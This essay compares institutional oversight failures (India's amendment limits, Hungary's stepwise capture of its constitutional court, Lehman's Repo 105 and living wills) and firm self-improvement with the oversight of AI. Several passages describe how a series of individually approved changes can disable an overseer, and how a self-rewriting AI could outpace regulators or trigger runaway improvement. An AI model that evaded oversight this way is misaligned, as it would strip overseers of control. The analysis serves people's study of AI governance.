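India's constitution of 1950 contains no list of this kind. Indian judges worked out a limit on amendments, with some help from German experience. In a 1965 lecture in Varanasi, the German legal scholar Dietrich Conrad asked whether India's Parliament could use its amending power to bring back rule by a Mughal emperor. Indian lawyers took his argument to the Supreme Court.

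Article 368 of India's constitution lets Parliament amend the constitution if two-thirds of the members voting in each house agree and they make up a majority of that house's total membership. Some amendments also need the consent of half the states. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to five, that Parliament could not use this power to take away fundamental rights. Parliament responded in 1971 by using Article 368 to amend the article itself, so that it allowed Parliament to add to, vary or repeal any provision of the constitution.

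Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was then challenging the state's land reforms, and his case became the test of the new text. Thirteen judges heard it over 68 days. In April 1973 they upheld the rewriting of Article 368, so they did not see Ross's puzzle as an obstacle. But seven of the thirteen also held that Parliament could not use the article to destroy the constitution's *basic structure*. They relied largely on the word "amend," reasoning that an amended constitution still exists afterwards, so a power to amend it is not a power to replace it. The majority never agreed on a list of what the basic structure includes. Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism.

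In terms of Ross's steps, the judges read an additional condition into line 1. Parliament cannot remove it by moving to line 3, because it can change any word of the constitution but not the court's interpretation of those words.

Indira Gandhi's government responded to the ruling the next day by passing over three senior judges from the majority and choosing one of the dissenters, A. N. Ray, as the next chief justice. The three judges resigned. In 1975, after Gandhi had declared a state of emergency, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the doctrine, but he dissolved the bench after two days. The next year Parliament, with many opposition leaders in jail, added two clauses to Article 368. One barred courts from questioning an amendment on any ground, and the other removed all limits on the amending power.

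The Supreme Court struck both clauses down in *Minerva Mills* (1980), a case brought by the owners of a textile mill that the government had nationalized. Chief Justice Chandrachud reasoned that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited, and that the limit on Parliament's amending power was itself part of the basic structure.

The doctrine survived, but it didn't protect Indians from much of what happened in between. In 1976 the same court ruled, by four votes to one, that people detained under the emergency could not ask judges to review their detention. Voters removed Gandhi's government the following year.

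Critics object that the doctrine gives judges a power that nobody can amend, and their best evidence is a case from 2015. Since 1993, India's senior judges have in effect chosen new judges. Parliament voted almost unanimously in 2014 to give the task to a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent citizens, and more than half of the states agreed. The Supreme Court was ruling on its own members' power to choose their colleagues when it struck down the amendment, four to one, on the ground that judicial independence is part of the basic structure.

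Defenders of the doctrine reply that the court can only refuse amendments, not write them, and that if a government had a hand in appointments, it would soon decide what counts as basic. Ray's promotion shows that this worry is reasonable. A larger bench could overrule the 1973 decision, but under the present system judges would have picked its members too. This makes the court hard for a government to capture and hard for anyone but judges to correct.

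### Hungary, 2010 to 2013

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament with about 53% of the vote. This gave them the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, without a referendum. A 1995 provision required a four-fifths vote to settle how parliament would draft a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal that provision, and Fidesz did so that July. Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, by contrast, a supermajority requirement in a company's charter can be changed only by the same supermajority.

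Fidesz also began changing the Constitutional Court, which could strike down its laws. Until 2010, each party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated judges, so a government needed some support from the opposition. Seats on the new committee matched the parties' shares of seats in parliament, so Fidesz could nominate judges alone. The Hungarian human rights lawyers Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that later appointments were formally legal, but note that Fidesz had written the rules by itself to extend its own power.

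When Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax in autumn 2010, parliament passed the tax again and barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. It also adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with only the votes of Fidesz and its ally. Parliament would now choose the court's president, and judges' terms rose from nine years to twelve.

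According to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), Hungary's Constitutional Court warned in 2011 about abuse of the amending power, but held that it could review only whether parliament had followed the right procedure. In 2012 it annulled some of the "transitional provisions" that parliament had passed separately and declared part of the Fundamental Law. That declaration would have put the provisions beyond review, but the court did not accept it as decisive.

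Parliament then used the Fourth Amendment to move many of the contested provisions into the Fundamental Law itself. The amendment also expressly limited the court to checking the procedure by which parliament adopts amendments. When the amendment was challenged in 2013, the majority applied the limit that the amendment had just created. In Ross's terms, the majority used line 3 to decide whether line 3 was valid. András Bragyova dissented, arguing that the court should have judged the amendment by the constitution as it stood when parliament adopted it, which did not yet contain that limit.

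Parliament published each of these changes, so a lawyer could easily compare the old and new texts. Many of the changes also looked fairly ordinary, since other countries have fifteen-member constitutional courts, courts that cannot review amendments, or parliaments that elect constitutional judges. A court is still some check on a government if it is independent but has narrow powers, or if it is friendly to the government but has broad powers. By the spring of 2013, however, Fidesz had both chosen most of the judges and taken away their power to reject an amendment because of its content.

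A series of changes can disable an overseer even when every step is public and readable. In Germany one vote was nearly enough. In Hungary it took about three years. The judges there had seen the danger by 2011, but their job was to review one change at a time, and nobody had the standing to refuse the combination. An overseer who checks each change separately, whether in a state or in an AI system, can approve them all and end up unable to check any more.

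### What the April 2026 election changed

Fidesz had governed for 16 years when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of April 12, 2026, taking 141 of the 199 seats in a parliament that had by then been made smaller, where 133 were needed to change the constitution (Verfassungsblog, *Constitutional Repair!*, 2026). Sadurski notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026) that Tisza got 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and that the same electoral system had given Fidesz 68% of the seats for the same share of the vote four years earlier.

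The Fundamental Law reserves about 35 areas, from taxes to family policy, for *cardinal laws*, which parliament can pass only with a two-thirds majority. A government with a simple majority could have changed none of them, according to Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*. Tisza won eight seats more than it needed for two-thirds. With nine fewer, it would still have won the election comfortably but would have left most of Orbán's system in place.

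With its two-thirds, Tisza moved fast. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. On July 13 it passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the session, as Statement's *Hungary Moves to Oust Orban-Era President in Constitutional Overhaul* reports. The amendment:

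- removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had elected in 2024;
- let constitutional judges choose their own president again, cut their terms back to nine years and restored a retirement age of 70;
- gave the court back its power to review tax and budget laws;
- reduced the number of areas that need a two-thirds vote;
- barred anyone with 12 years in parliament from standing again, which rules out 22 of Fidesz's 52 members.

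The public had five days to comment on the draft amendment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) notes that Hungarian law requires at least eight days even for an ordinary bill.

Sulyok expected to be removed. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use amendments to settle individual cases, but the court dropped the matter because too many judges withdrew. The court needs at least ten members to decide, according to Daily News Hungary. Once parliament had passed the amendment, he could send it to the court only on procedural grounds and otherwise had to sign it, according to I-CONnect's *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang*. He signed it and accused Magyar's party of trampling on the basic values of a free society, the German broadcaster DW reported.

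Opponents then challenged the new amendments in court. The judges dismissed the challenge in August, holding that the limit Fidesz had written in 2013 allowed them to review only procedure. Péter Polt, the court's president, whom the new retirement age was about to remove, dissented. He wanted the court to examine whether the changes were really amendments, as it had in 2012 against Fidesz. Verfassungsblog calls this a reversal of positions, but objects to treating the two governments alike when the new one was dismantling what Fidesz had built to entrench itself.

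The election shows that a later majority can undo such changes, even after 16 years, using the same powers that made them. This also worries critics. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that winning an election does not entitle a majority to hollow out a country's institutions. The Helsinki Committee supports the aim of restoring the rule of law, but it and Human Rights Watch warned that removing a president by a one-off amendment lets any later two-thirds majority cut short the term of any official it dislikes.

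The repeal has not brought back the court of 2010 either. Most of its old rules have returned, but only four of the fifteen judges had to leave on September 1. Fazekas and her colleagues favored removing every judge chosen by a single party and giving today's opposition a real say in the replacements, but Parliament did neither. It also kept the 2013 limit on the court's power to review constitutional amendments, which now protects Tisza.

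Magyar has promised a new constitution, to be prepared over about a year and then put to a referendum. A draft law published on December 4 would create a 40-member body to help prepare it. According to *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026), governing-party members of parliament would nominate ten members and the parliamentary opposition six, with the rest coming from smaller parties, civic groups, the legal profession and academia. In *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), the political scientist Gábor Török sees real restraint in the proposal, but says that the body will have no power to decide anything and that the government will write the final text. Under the present rules, 133 votes in parliament are enough to adopt it.

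## Lehman Brothers and the rules that made banks describe themselves

Hungary's parliament published every amendment it passed. Companies publish much less about how they organize themselves, and a large one can shift assets among its subsidiaries or loosen its internal limits without the public noticing. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, did both in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Government staff were working in its offices for the last six months before the filing.

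### A bank made of many companies

Counts of the companies that made up Lehman vary widely. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. An internal Lehman document gives more than 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries, sorted into three tiers mainly by size. IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* puts the figure at over 7,000 legal entities in 40 countries. These counts presumably use different definitions, but an official planning for Lehman's failure would have had to know which one to use.

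Lehman's managers ran it as one worldwide business, and money moved between its subsidiaries every day. The parent company in New York collected cash and sent some of it back out to the London brokerage. An official posted to Lehman by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared these transfers to three-card monte, a street con in which the dealer shuffles cards too fast for the player to follow. He and his colleagues never adequately understood the transfers. The New York Fed's chief lawyer didn't learn that the London brokerage depended on its parent for cash until the day the parent went bankrupt.

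In bankruptcy, the boundaries between subsidiaries helped decide who got paid. Lehman was party to more than 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its foreign companies were subject to the insolvency laws of more than 80 jurisdictions. Lehman had hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before filing, partly because managers feared that planning for failure would bring it on. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost creditors as much as $75 billion, but also mention a view that the losses on derivatives were small. A year later, a report by the Congressional Research Service (2009) still had gaps because information about the failure was scarce or unclear.

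### Repo 105

The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out what had happened. His account of Lehman's bookkeeping fills one of the nine volumes of the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

Investment banks borrow much of their money through repurchase agreements, or "repos." The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. This is a loan in all but name, so the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet, along with the debt. In what Lehman called a Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. It treated the larger cushion as a reason to record the deal as a sale. The procedure went as follows:

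1. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman exchanged securities for cash and took the securities off its balance sheet. Its total assets stayed the same, because the cash replaced them.
2. It used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced both its assets and its debts.
3. It drew up its public accounts as of the last day of the quarter.
4. A few days later, it borrowed money, bought the securities back and returned them to the balance sheet.

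The aim was to lower Lehman's net leverage, the ratio of most of its assets to its owners' tangible capital. From mid-2007 investors and rating agencies were watching this number closely, and selling real estate at a loss to improve it would have raised doubts about the value of everything Lehman kept. Valukas gives these figures:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without them |
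|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material. Lehman had adapted to how outsiders measured it, like the French peasants who built houses with fewer windows to pay less tax.

Lehman could do this because it had subsidiaries in several countries. It could not find an American law firm willing to say that the deals were true sales under US law. The London firm Linklaters gave such an opinion under English law, so Lehman's American companies sent their securities to the London brokerage, which did the deals for them.

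All of this was easy to see inside Lehman. From April 2008, a daily report to senior executives included the Repo 105 figures. Management had set a limit of $25 billion, but Lehman used about twice that in each of the first two quarters of 2008. John Feraca, who had run a funding desk, told Valukas that "there was transparency, but there was no stoppage." Bart McDade, who became president that June and began cutting the deals back, had called them "another drug we r on" in an e-mail.

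Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and the government's monitors all told Valukas they had not known. He found enough evidence to support claims against several executives and Ernst & Young, but he did not decide whether the accounting broke the technical rules.

### What the regulators knew

The SEC supervised Lehman under a voluntary program that the big investment banks had joined to avoid supervision by the European Union. After another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed placed teams inside Lehman. Valukas told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010) that he had seen no sign of the SEC asking even the basic questions that might have uncovered Repo 105.

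The SEC did know about other serious problems. Lehman had assured it in writing that its overall limit on risk "could not be exceeded under any circumstances." In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over that limit, which it had recently raised. They asked only whether the right people at Lehman had been told. Lehman ended the breaches that year by raising the limit again to fit the risks it had already taken. The SEC had the standing to object but allowed it.

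The SEC also knew that Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out commercial real estate, among the firm's riskiest assets. The tests Lehman shared with the SEC all showed losses below $4 billion. When Lehman experimentally added the missing assets, one test showed losses of $9.4 billion and another showed $13.4 billion.

In June 2008 the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit at Citibank as money it could use at once, although withdrawing it would have disrupted Lehman's business there. The SEC disapproved but did not make Lehman stop, and Valukas found it remarkable that nobody asked whether there were other such deposits. By August the New York Fed had noticed that Lehman's total of available funds also included collateral held by JPMorgan. It subtracted these sums in its own calculations but did nothing about the public figure. On September 10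 Lehman announced that it had about $41 billion available, but two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash.

Each agency had a reason to think acting was someone else's job. Ben Bernanke, then Federal Reserve chairman, testified in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (2010) that the Fed was not Lehman's supervisor because Lehman owned no commercial bank. The SEC's former chairman told Valukas that his agency had authority over Lehman's brokerage but not over its parent. Valukas rejected this claim because the program's rules covered the parent. According to Courthouse News, Valukas told Congress that the Fed had lacked the authority and the SEC had lacked the skills.

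More information might not have saved Lehman. One former SEC official said his colleagues put little trust in leverage ratios, so the size of the Repo 105 deals would not have alarmed them. The hidden deals misled investors, but the regulator could see Lehman's risk limits and did nothing about them.

### Living wills

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 165(d) makes the largest banking groups write plans for their own bankruptcy, officially called resolution plans and usually called *living wills*. The requirement first applied to groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though regulators can include some smaller groups. A plan has to work without a government bailout, and the law says it must set out:

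- the group's ownership structure, assets, debts and contractual obligations;
- which companies in the group have guaranteed the debts of others;
- its main trading partners, and who holds its collateral;
- how its insured bank is protected from risks elsewhere in the group.

The regulations also require a map linking each main line of business to the legal entities that carry it out, and to the funding, staff and computer systems those entities share. If Lehman had written such a plan, it should have shown that the London brokerage relied on New York for cash.

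The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, then judge the plan in stages:

1. If both agencies find that the plan is not credible, or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they notify the group of its "deficiencies." They call a less serious weakness a "shortcoming."
2. The group submits a revised plan, including any changes it will make to its business or structure.
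3. If the deficiencies remain, the agencies can jointly impose stricter requirements for capital or cash, or restrict the group's growth and activities.
4. If the group has still not fixed them two years later, the agencies can order it to sell parts of itself.

The law lets regulators penalize a bank that is solvent and has cheated nobody because it cannot explain how its parts would be separated if it failed. At Lehman, officials had to work out the structure themselves.

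### What the plans achieved

The agencies used these powers in April 2016, when they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Fed alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced a penalty. By December, four of the five had corrected their plans. Wells Fargo had not, partly because it lacked adequate rules for deciding what each subsidiary should do. The agencies barred it from setting up new international banking companies or buying nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it revised its plan again.

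The agencies have not jointly found a deficiency at any of the eight since, but they found shortcomings at four of them in 2017, six in 2019, one in 2022 and four in 2024. In 2019 the main concern was whether banks could produce reliable data in a crisis. In 2024 it was how they would unwind their derivatives, which had also been among the hardest parts of Lehman's bankruptcy. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness that year a deficiency, but the Fed disagreed, so it counted as a shortcoming.

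Banks also became somewhat simpler. Linda Goldberg and April Meehl of the New York Fed found that large American banking groups had fewer legal entities on average a decade after the crisis than before it. Living wills probably contributed, since regulators pressed banks to justify their structures, but banks were also selling businesses and adapting to other new rules.

The agencies' latest reviews are milder. In May 2026 they reported no shortcomings or deficiencies at the eight largest American banks or at 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking organizations* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, an FDIC board member, abstained from the vote to release the feedback letters. In September the agencies doubted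 that American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in it or in 14 others, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the plans have improved or the agencies have become more lenient, because most of each plan is confidential.

A separate FDIC rule requires resolution plans from insured banks themselves, rather than from the groups that own them, and the FDIC is cutting it back. It eased the requirements for filings from July 2025, then proposed a broader revision in June 2026. *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements* (Roland, 2026) reports that the threshold would rise from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. The proposal would also remove more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule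 for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Banks would still describe their corporate structure, key staff and information systems, but Compliance Alliance notes that the FDIC would stop judging whether the plans are credible and banks would no longer publish any part of them. Section 165(d) is not changing for now, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, wants quick access to operating data instead of long narratives written by banks. Silicon Valley Bank's failure gives his view some support. The bank sent the FDIC its first resolution plan in December 2022 and failed three months later, and the FDIC then needed more than two weeks to find a buyer. But a bank has less reason to describe itself well if nobody has to judge its plan.

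None of the eight largest American banks has failed since 2010, so nobody has had to carry out one of their plans. The nearest test abroad was discouraging. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS.

### Whether AI is any more opaque

Lehman is strong evidence that outsiders cannot generally follow what a large institution is doing. One could conclude that opaque AI systems are nothing new, since governments already license and rely on banks that nobody fully understands.

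Lehman was opaque mostly because people kept quiet or failed to ask, and an investigator with a court's authority could overcome that. Valukas's team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages. In his first interview, McDade denied knowing that Repo 105 deals had ever exceeded $20 billion, but in his second he acknowledged that he had known the volume and had ordered a cap. Several other executives said they could not remember the amounts, but investigators could check the daily reports. Investigators also learned from e-mails why people had done the deals, which the accounts could not have shown.

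Researchers will find no such e-mail in a model's weights, and a model can't be charged with perjury for explaining its own behavior falsely, so the opacity of weights is a different problem from Lehman's. The law can still reach the people and contracts around a model. It could require an AI company to state which version was running, who approved each change and what each system had permission to alter. It could also let regulators refuse the next change if an answer was poor, as section 165(d) does for banks. But regulators would have to insist on full answers, since companies can redact what they hand over.

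Timing would be harder to fix. The eight largest banks normally file a group plan every two years, and only every other plan has to be a full one. Between September 9 and 12, 2008, the assets Lehman could easily turn into cash fell from $24.7 billion to $1.4 billion. Officials could still have used a plan to see which subsidiaries would run out of money first, because Lehman's legal structure did not change in those three days. An AI system that rewrites its own scaffold every night could make that kind of description out of date before anyone reads it.

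## Indian textile mills and the limits of self-improvement in firms

Whether regulators can keep up with an AI system that rewrites itself depends partly on whether the gains from each rewrite shrink. If they do, the system may settle into a form that people have time to study. Companies have redesigned themselves for centuries, often with help from consultants, and none has improved without limit. Some people conclude that AI systems need not improve without limit either.

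### The argument from firms

People repeatedly made this argument in online forums about AI risk. Its first step, taken from Good, is that a company smarter than any of the people in it should be able to design a better company, which could design a better one still. Consulting firms specialize in this kind of work, yet no series of ever-better companies has followed.

Some participants replied that a company's improvements don't build on one another, so the comparison with AI fails. Others gave the good counterexample of Eclipse, a program for writing programs. Its developers use it to write Eclipse itself, so a better version helps them make the next one. The objectors then claimed only a difference of degree. Companies do make gains, they said, but each gain produces less than one further gain of the same size.

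Firms' self-improvement may be limited partly because companies copy themselves poorly. They have nothing like source code, so a manager who wants a second factory to work like the first must train new people, who will do some things differently. Fast-food chains open thousands of nearly identical restaurants, but participants disagreed about how far this extends beyond simple businesses. I. J. Good's argument requires only that a company can build a better company, not that it can copy itself.

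A more convincing reason is that companies consist of people with their own aims. When a company finds a way to become more profitable, its managers can pay themselves more or waste the money on bad investments. The state may also take the money, as it took the Catholic Church's wealth in England and France. On this view, people take the gains before the company can reinvest them.

If these are what hold companies back, the argument offers little reassurance about AI, because a program can copy itself exactly and has no shareholders or managers inside it to divert the proceeds. (Whether AI agents might have aims of their own is a separate question.) AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, adds that companies are superhuman only at work that divides into human-sized pieces, such as designing all the parts of a smartphone. No company could write an operating system in a minute,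 however many people it hired, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity. An AI system that thought faster or better than people might therefore succeed where companies have not.

### Robin Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson made a more careful case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped people make other tools, often in loops. Sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but the burst usually fades. He thought at most three such bursts in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

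Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that seeks investment to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep them to itself and eventually take over much of the world economy. Most investors would turn it down. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of an effort to make people, including its own staff, better at solving problems. The mouse came into wide use, but the laboratory did not get far ahead of everyone else.

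Hanson accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project could do this alone, because progress usually comes from many small improvements that different groups make, sell and copy. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had done little to improve the inventors' brains. People had improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same, he argued, but an AI system could work on the part of itself that does the designing.

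Hanson's version of the future would be easier to oversee. If many groups improve at about the same pace, a regulator can use one company's systems to help inspect another's, and no single developer gets far ahead of everyone who might check it.

### The feedback factor

The disagreement about degree has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an initial gain has size 1, and every gain produces *k* times its own size in further gains. The first gain then leads to one of size *k*, which leads to one of *k*², and so on:

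S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying this series by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − 1, and therefore:

S = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The formula holds only when *k* is below 1. At 1 or more, the total grows without limit, though not necessarily quickly. If *k* is 1.1 and a round takes a year, the yearly gain takes about seven years to double.

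One forum participant compared companies to 0.9ˣ and AI to 1.1ˣ. Another pointed out that some companies, and the economy as a whole, do grow exponentially. But a growing company also hires more people, raises more money and borrows other people's inventions, so its growth doesn't show that its own improvements lead to further improvements at least as large.

The formula also shows why the record of companies is a poor guide to AI. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 only increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes any limit on the total. Even if every company so far has had a *k* below 1, an AI system that was only somewhat better at building on its gains could behave completely differently. A better comparison would require knowing roughly what *k* is in each case. Nobody has measured it directly for a company, but an experiment in India came fairly close to testing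 whether improvements in management lead to further improvements.

### Free consultants for 17 weaving firms

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) describe a randomized trial among large cotton weavers near Mumbai. They offered free management consulting to 66 firms, and 17 accepted. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need help or their senior managers couldn't spare a day a week. The 17 firms were all family businesses, with 28 plants between them and an average of about 270 employees per firm.

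The researchers chose 14 plants in 11 of the firms for the full treatment and six plants in the other six firms as controls. Consultants from a large international firm spent a month studying each plant and gave it an analysis and a list of recommendations. They spent four more months in the treatment plants, helping managers carry out the recommendations.

The recommendations covered 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines regularly, keeping the floor tidy, labeling yarn and paying bonuses for good work. Of the treatment plants, 93% already recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% looked at these records daily or sorted them by type, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

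The treatment plants went from using about 26% of the practices to about 63%. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that defects fell by roughly half, output rose by 9.4%, and productivity rose by 16.6% within a year. Each treatment plant made an estimated $325,000 more profit a year, roughly doubling its profits.

The project cost $1.3 million, or about $75,000 per treatment plant, because the consultants charged a reduced rate. A firm buying the same help at market rates would have paid about $250,000 and could have expected to recover the cost within a year.

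The evidence is unusually good because random assignment rules out the possibility that only well-run firms chose to reorganize, but it comes from 20 plants in one industry. The consultants also collected the data on their own success, although one of the researchers visited the factories about every other month to check it.

The changes also let owners see from the records what was happening in their plants, so they felt able to let plant managers make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and pay. Reorganization at Lehman, by contrast, had hidden things from the people responsible for them.

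These changes count as self-reorganization because the owners approved them, but the ideas came from outside consultants whom the owners had not sought and whom researchers paid. J-PAL suggests, while calling the evidence speculative, that owners either had never heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the control plants also received a list of recommendations but increased their adoption of the practices by only 12 percentage points. That was about a third of the increase in the treatment plants, where consultants spent four months on site. A company may know how it could improve and still need hands-on help to do it.

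### What remained in 2017

Consultants and academics disagree about what should happen next in a case like this. Some, taking Toyota as their model, expect good management to start a continuing cycle of improvement, because a plant that measures its defects and tracks its stock can find the causes of the defects and start to manage the stock. This would mean a high *k*. Others expect firms to drop practices that don't suit them, so that treated plants eventually look like other plants. At one leading consulting firm, the common view was that such changes last about three years.

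Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back to all 17 firms in 2017 and found something in between. The share of the 38 practices in use had changed as follows:

| Plants | Before the trial | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their gain, and the control plants had lost 66% of theirs. Because both groups had lost ground, the gap the consultants had created was still about 20 percentage points. The research team's advance predictions had been too pessimistic.

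Plants kept practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stock, such as recording defects by type, clearing out old yarn and maintaining machines before they broke. No plant that adopted any of these three dropped it. Plants were much more likely to take down the written procedures and charts on their walls, or to stop holding daily meetings about defects, which took managers' time.

The arrival of a new plant manager explained well over half of the practices dropped in the treatment plants. Some practices lapsed because the owners had become busy with other things, such as property or retail businesses, and others because the firm had decided they weren't worth the trouble. Plants were also more likely to abandon practices that had been rare in the industry before the trial.

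Some gains led to others. Owners copied the new practices to their other plants, which had caught up with the treatment plants by 2017. The treated firms also hired more consultants on their own initiative and became better at marketing, which the original consultants had not worked on. By 2017 they ran about 51% more looms per employee than they would have without the trial, from which Bloom and colleagues infer that each worker produced about 35% more. So *k* was clearly above zero. But every treatment plant's management score rose between 2008 and 2011 and then fell, so none entered the continuing cycle that the Toyota school predicts.

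The Indian plants also show that companies lose some of their improvements, which the formula leaves out. The series assumes that every gain lasts long enough to produce the next. Suppose that each gain would produce 1.5 further gains if the company kept it, but that the company loses 40% of its gains before it can build on them. The effective *k* is then 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, and total improvement levels off at 10 times the first gain instead of growing without limit. AI systems have an advantage here because an agent's instruction file stays the same when an engineer leaves, and nobody has to find time each morning to reinforce it.

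### Structural inertia

Companies may also change slowly because change is risky. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1977 and 1984 that customers, lenders and employees prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. Organizations meet these demands by fixing their routines, which makes them hard to change, and those that change something basic are more likely to fail. One change tends to force others, and a company misses opportunities while it reorganizes. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) uses a formal version of the theory to derive a theorem that the typical level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time, because selection favors those that resist change. The effect is stronger where organizations are more intricate and opaque. If the theorem's assumptions hold, surviving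 companies might improve slowly even when they still have plenty to improve.

### A model of AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the question about *k* to AI research as a whole. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term because people use it to mean so many things. Instead, they ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI makes AI progress speed up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power are fixed.

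Their model follows the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways. They do so directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or, more often, harder to find. They also make AI models more capable, and those models then help with the research. Let *a* be the percentage change in the rate of discovery that a 1% improvement in algorithms causes directly. Let *c* be the percentage by which the same improvement raises the models' capabilities, and *b* the percentage by which 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery. Progress accelerates by itself if:

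a + bc > 1

Economists call the left-hand side the total elasticity. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect *a* is well below 1, so companies have to keep adding researchers just to maintain their rate of progress. The new element is *bc*, the contribution of AI. If the total elasticity stays constant, it determines how long each doubling of efficiency takes:

| Total elasticity | Time for each doubling | Progress |
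|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | Slows down but never stops |
| 1 | The same as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | Accelerates |

If the first doubling takes a year and the total elasticity is 1.5, the doubling times in years are 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + …, which add up to about 3.4 by the earlier formula. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, though in practice something would run out first.

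Below 1, progress in the simple series has a ceiling, while progress in the model slows without reaching one. This is because the series follows the effects of a single gain, but the researchers in the model keep making discoveries with or without AI's help.

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition: the product of three numbers must exceed 1. This product is nearly the same quantity as *k* for AI research, because it measures how much further improvement in algorithms a 1% improvement eventually produces.

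1. The return to research is about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The effect of more capable models on research is mostly unknown.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capabilities is about 6.5, measured on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

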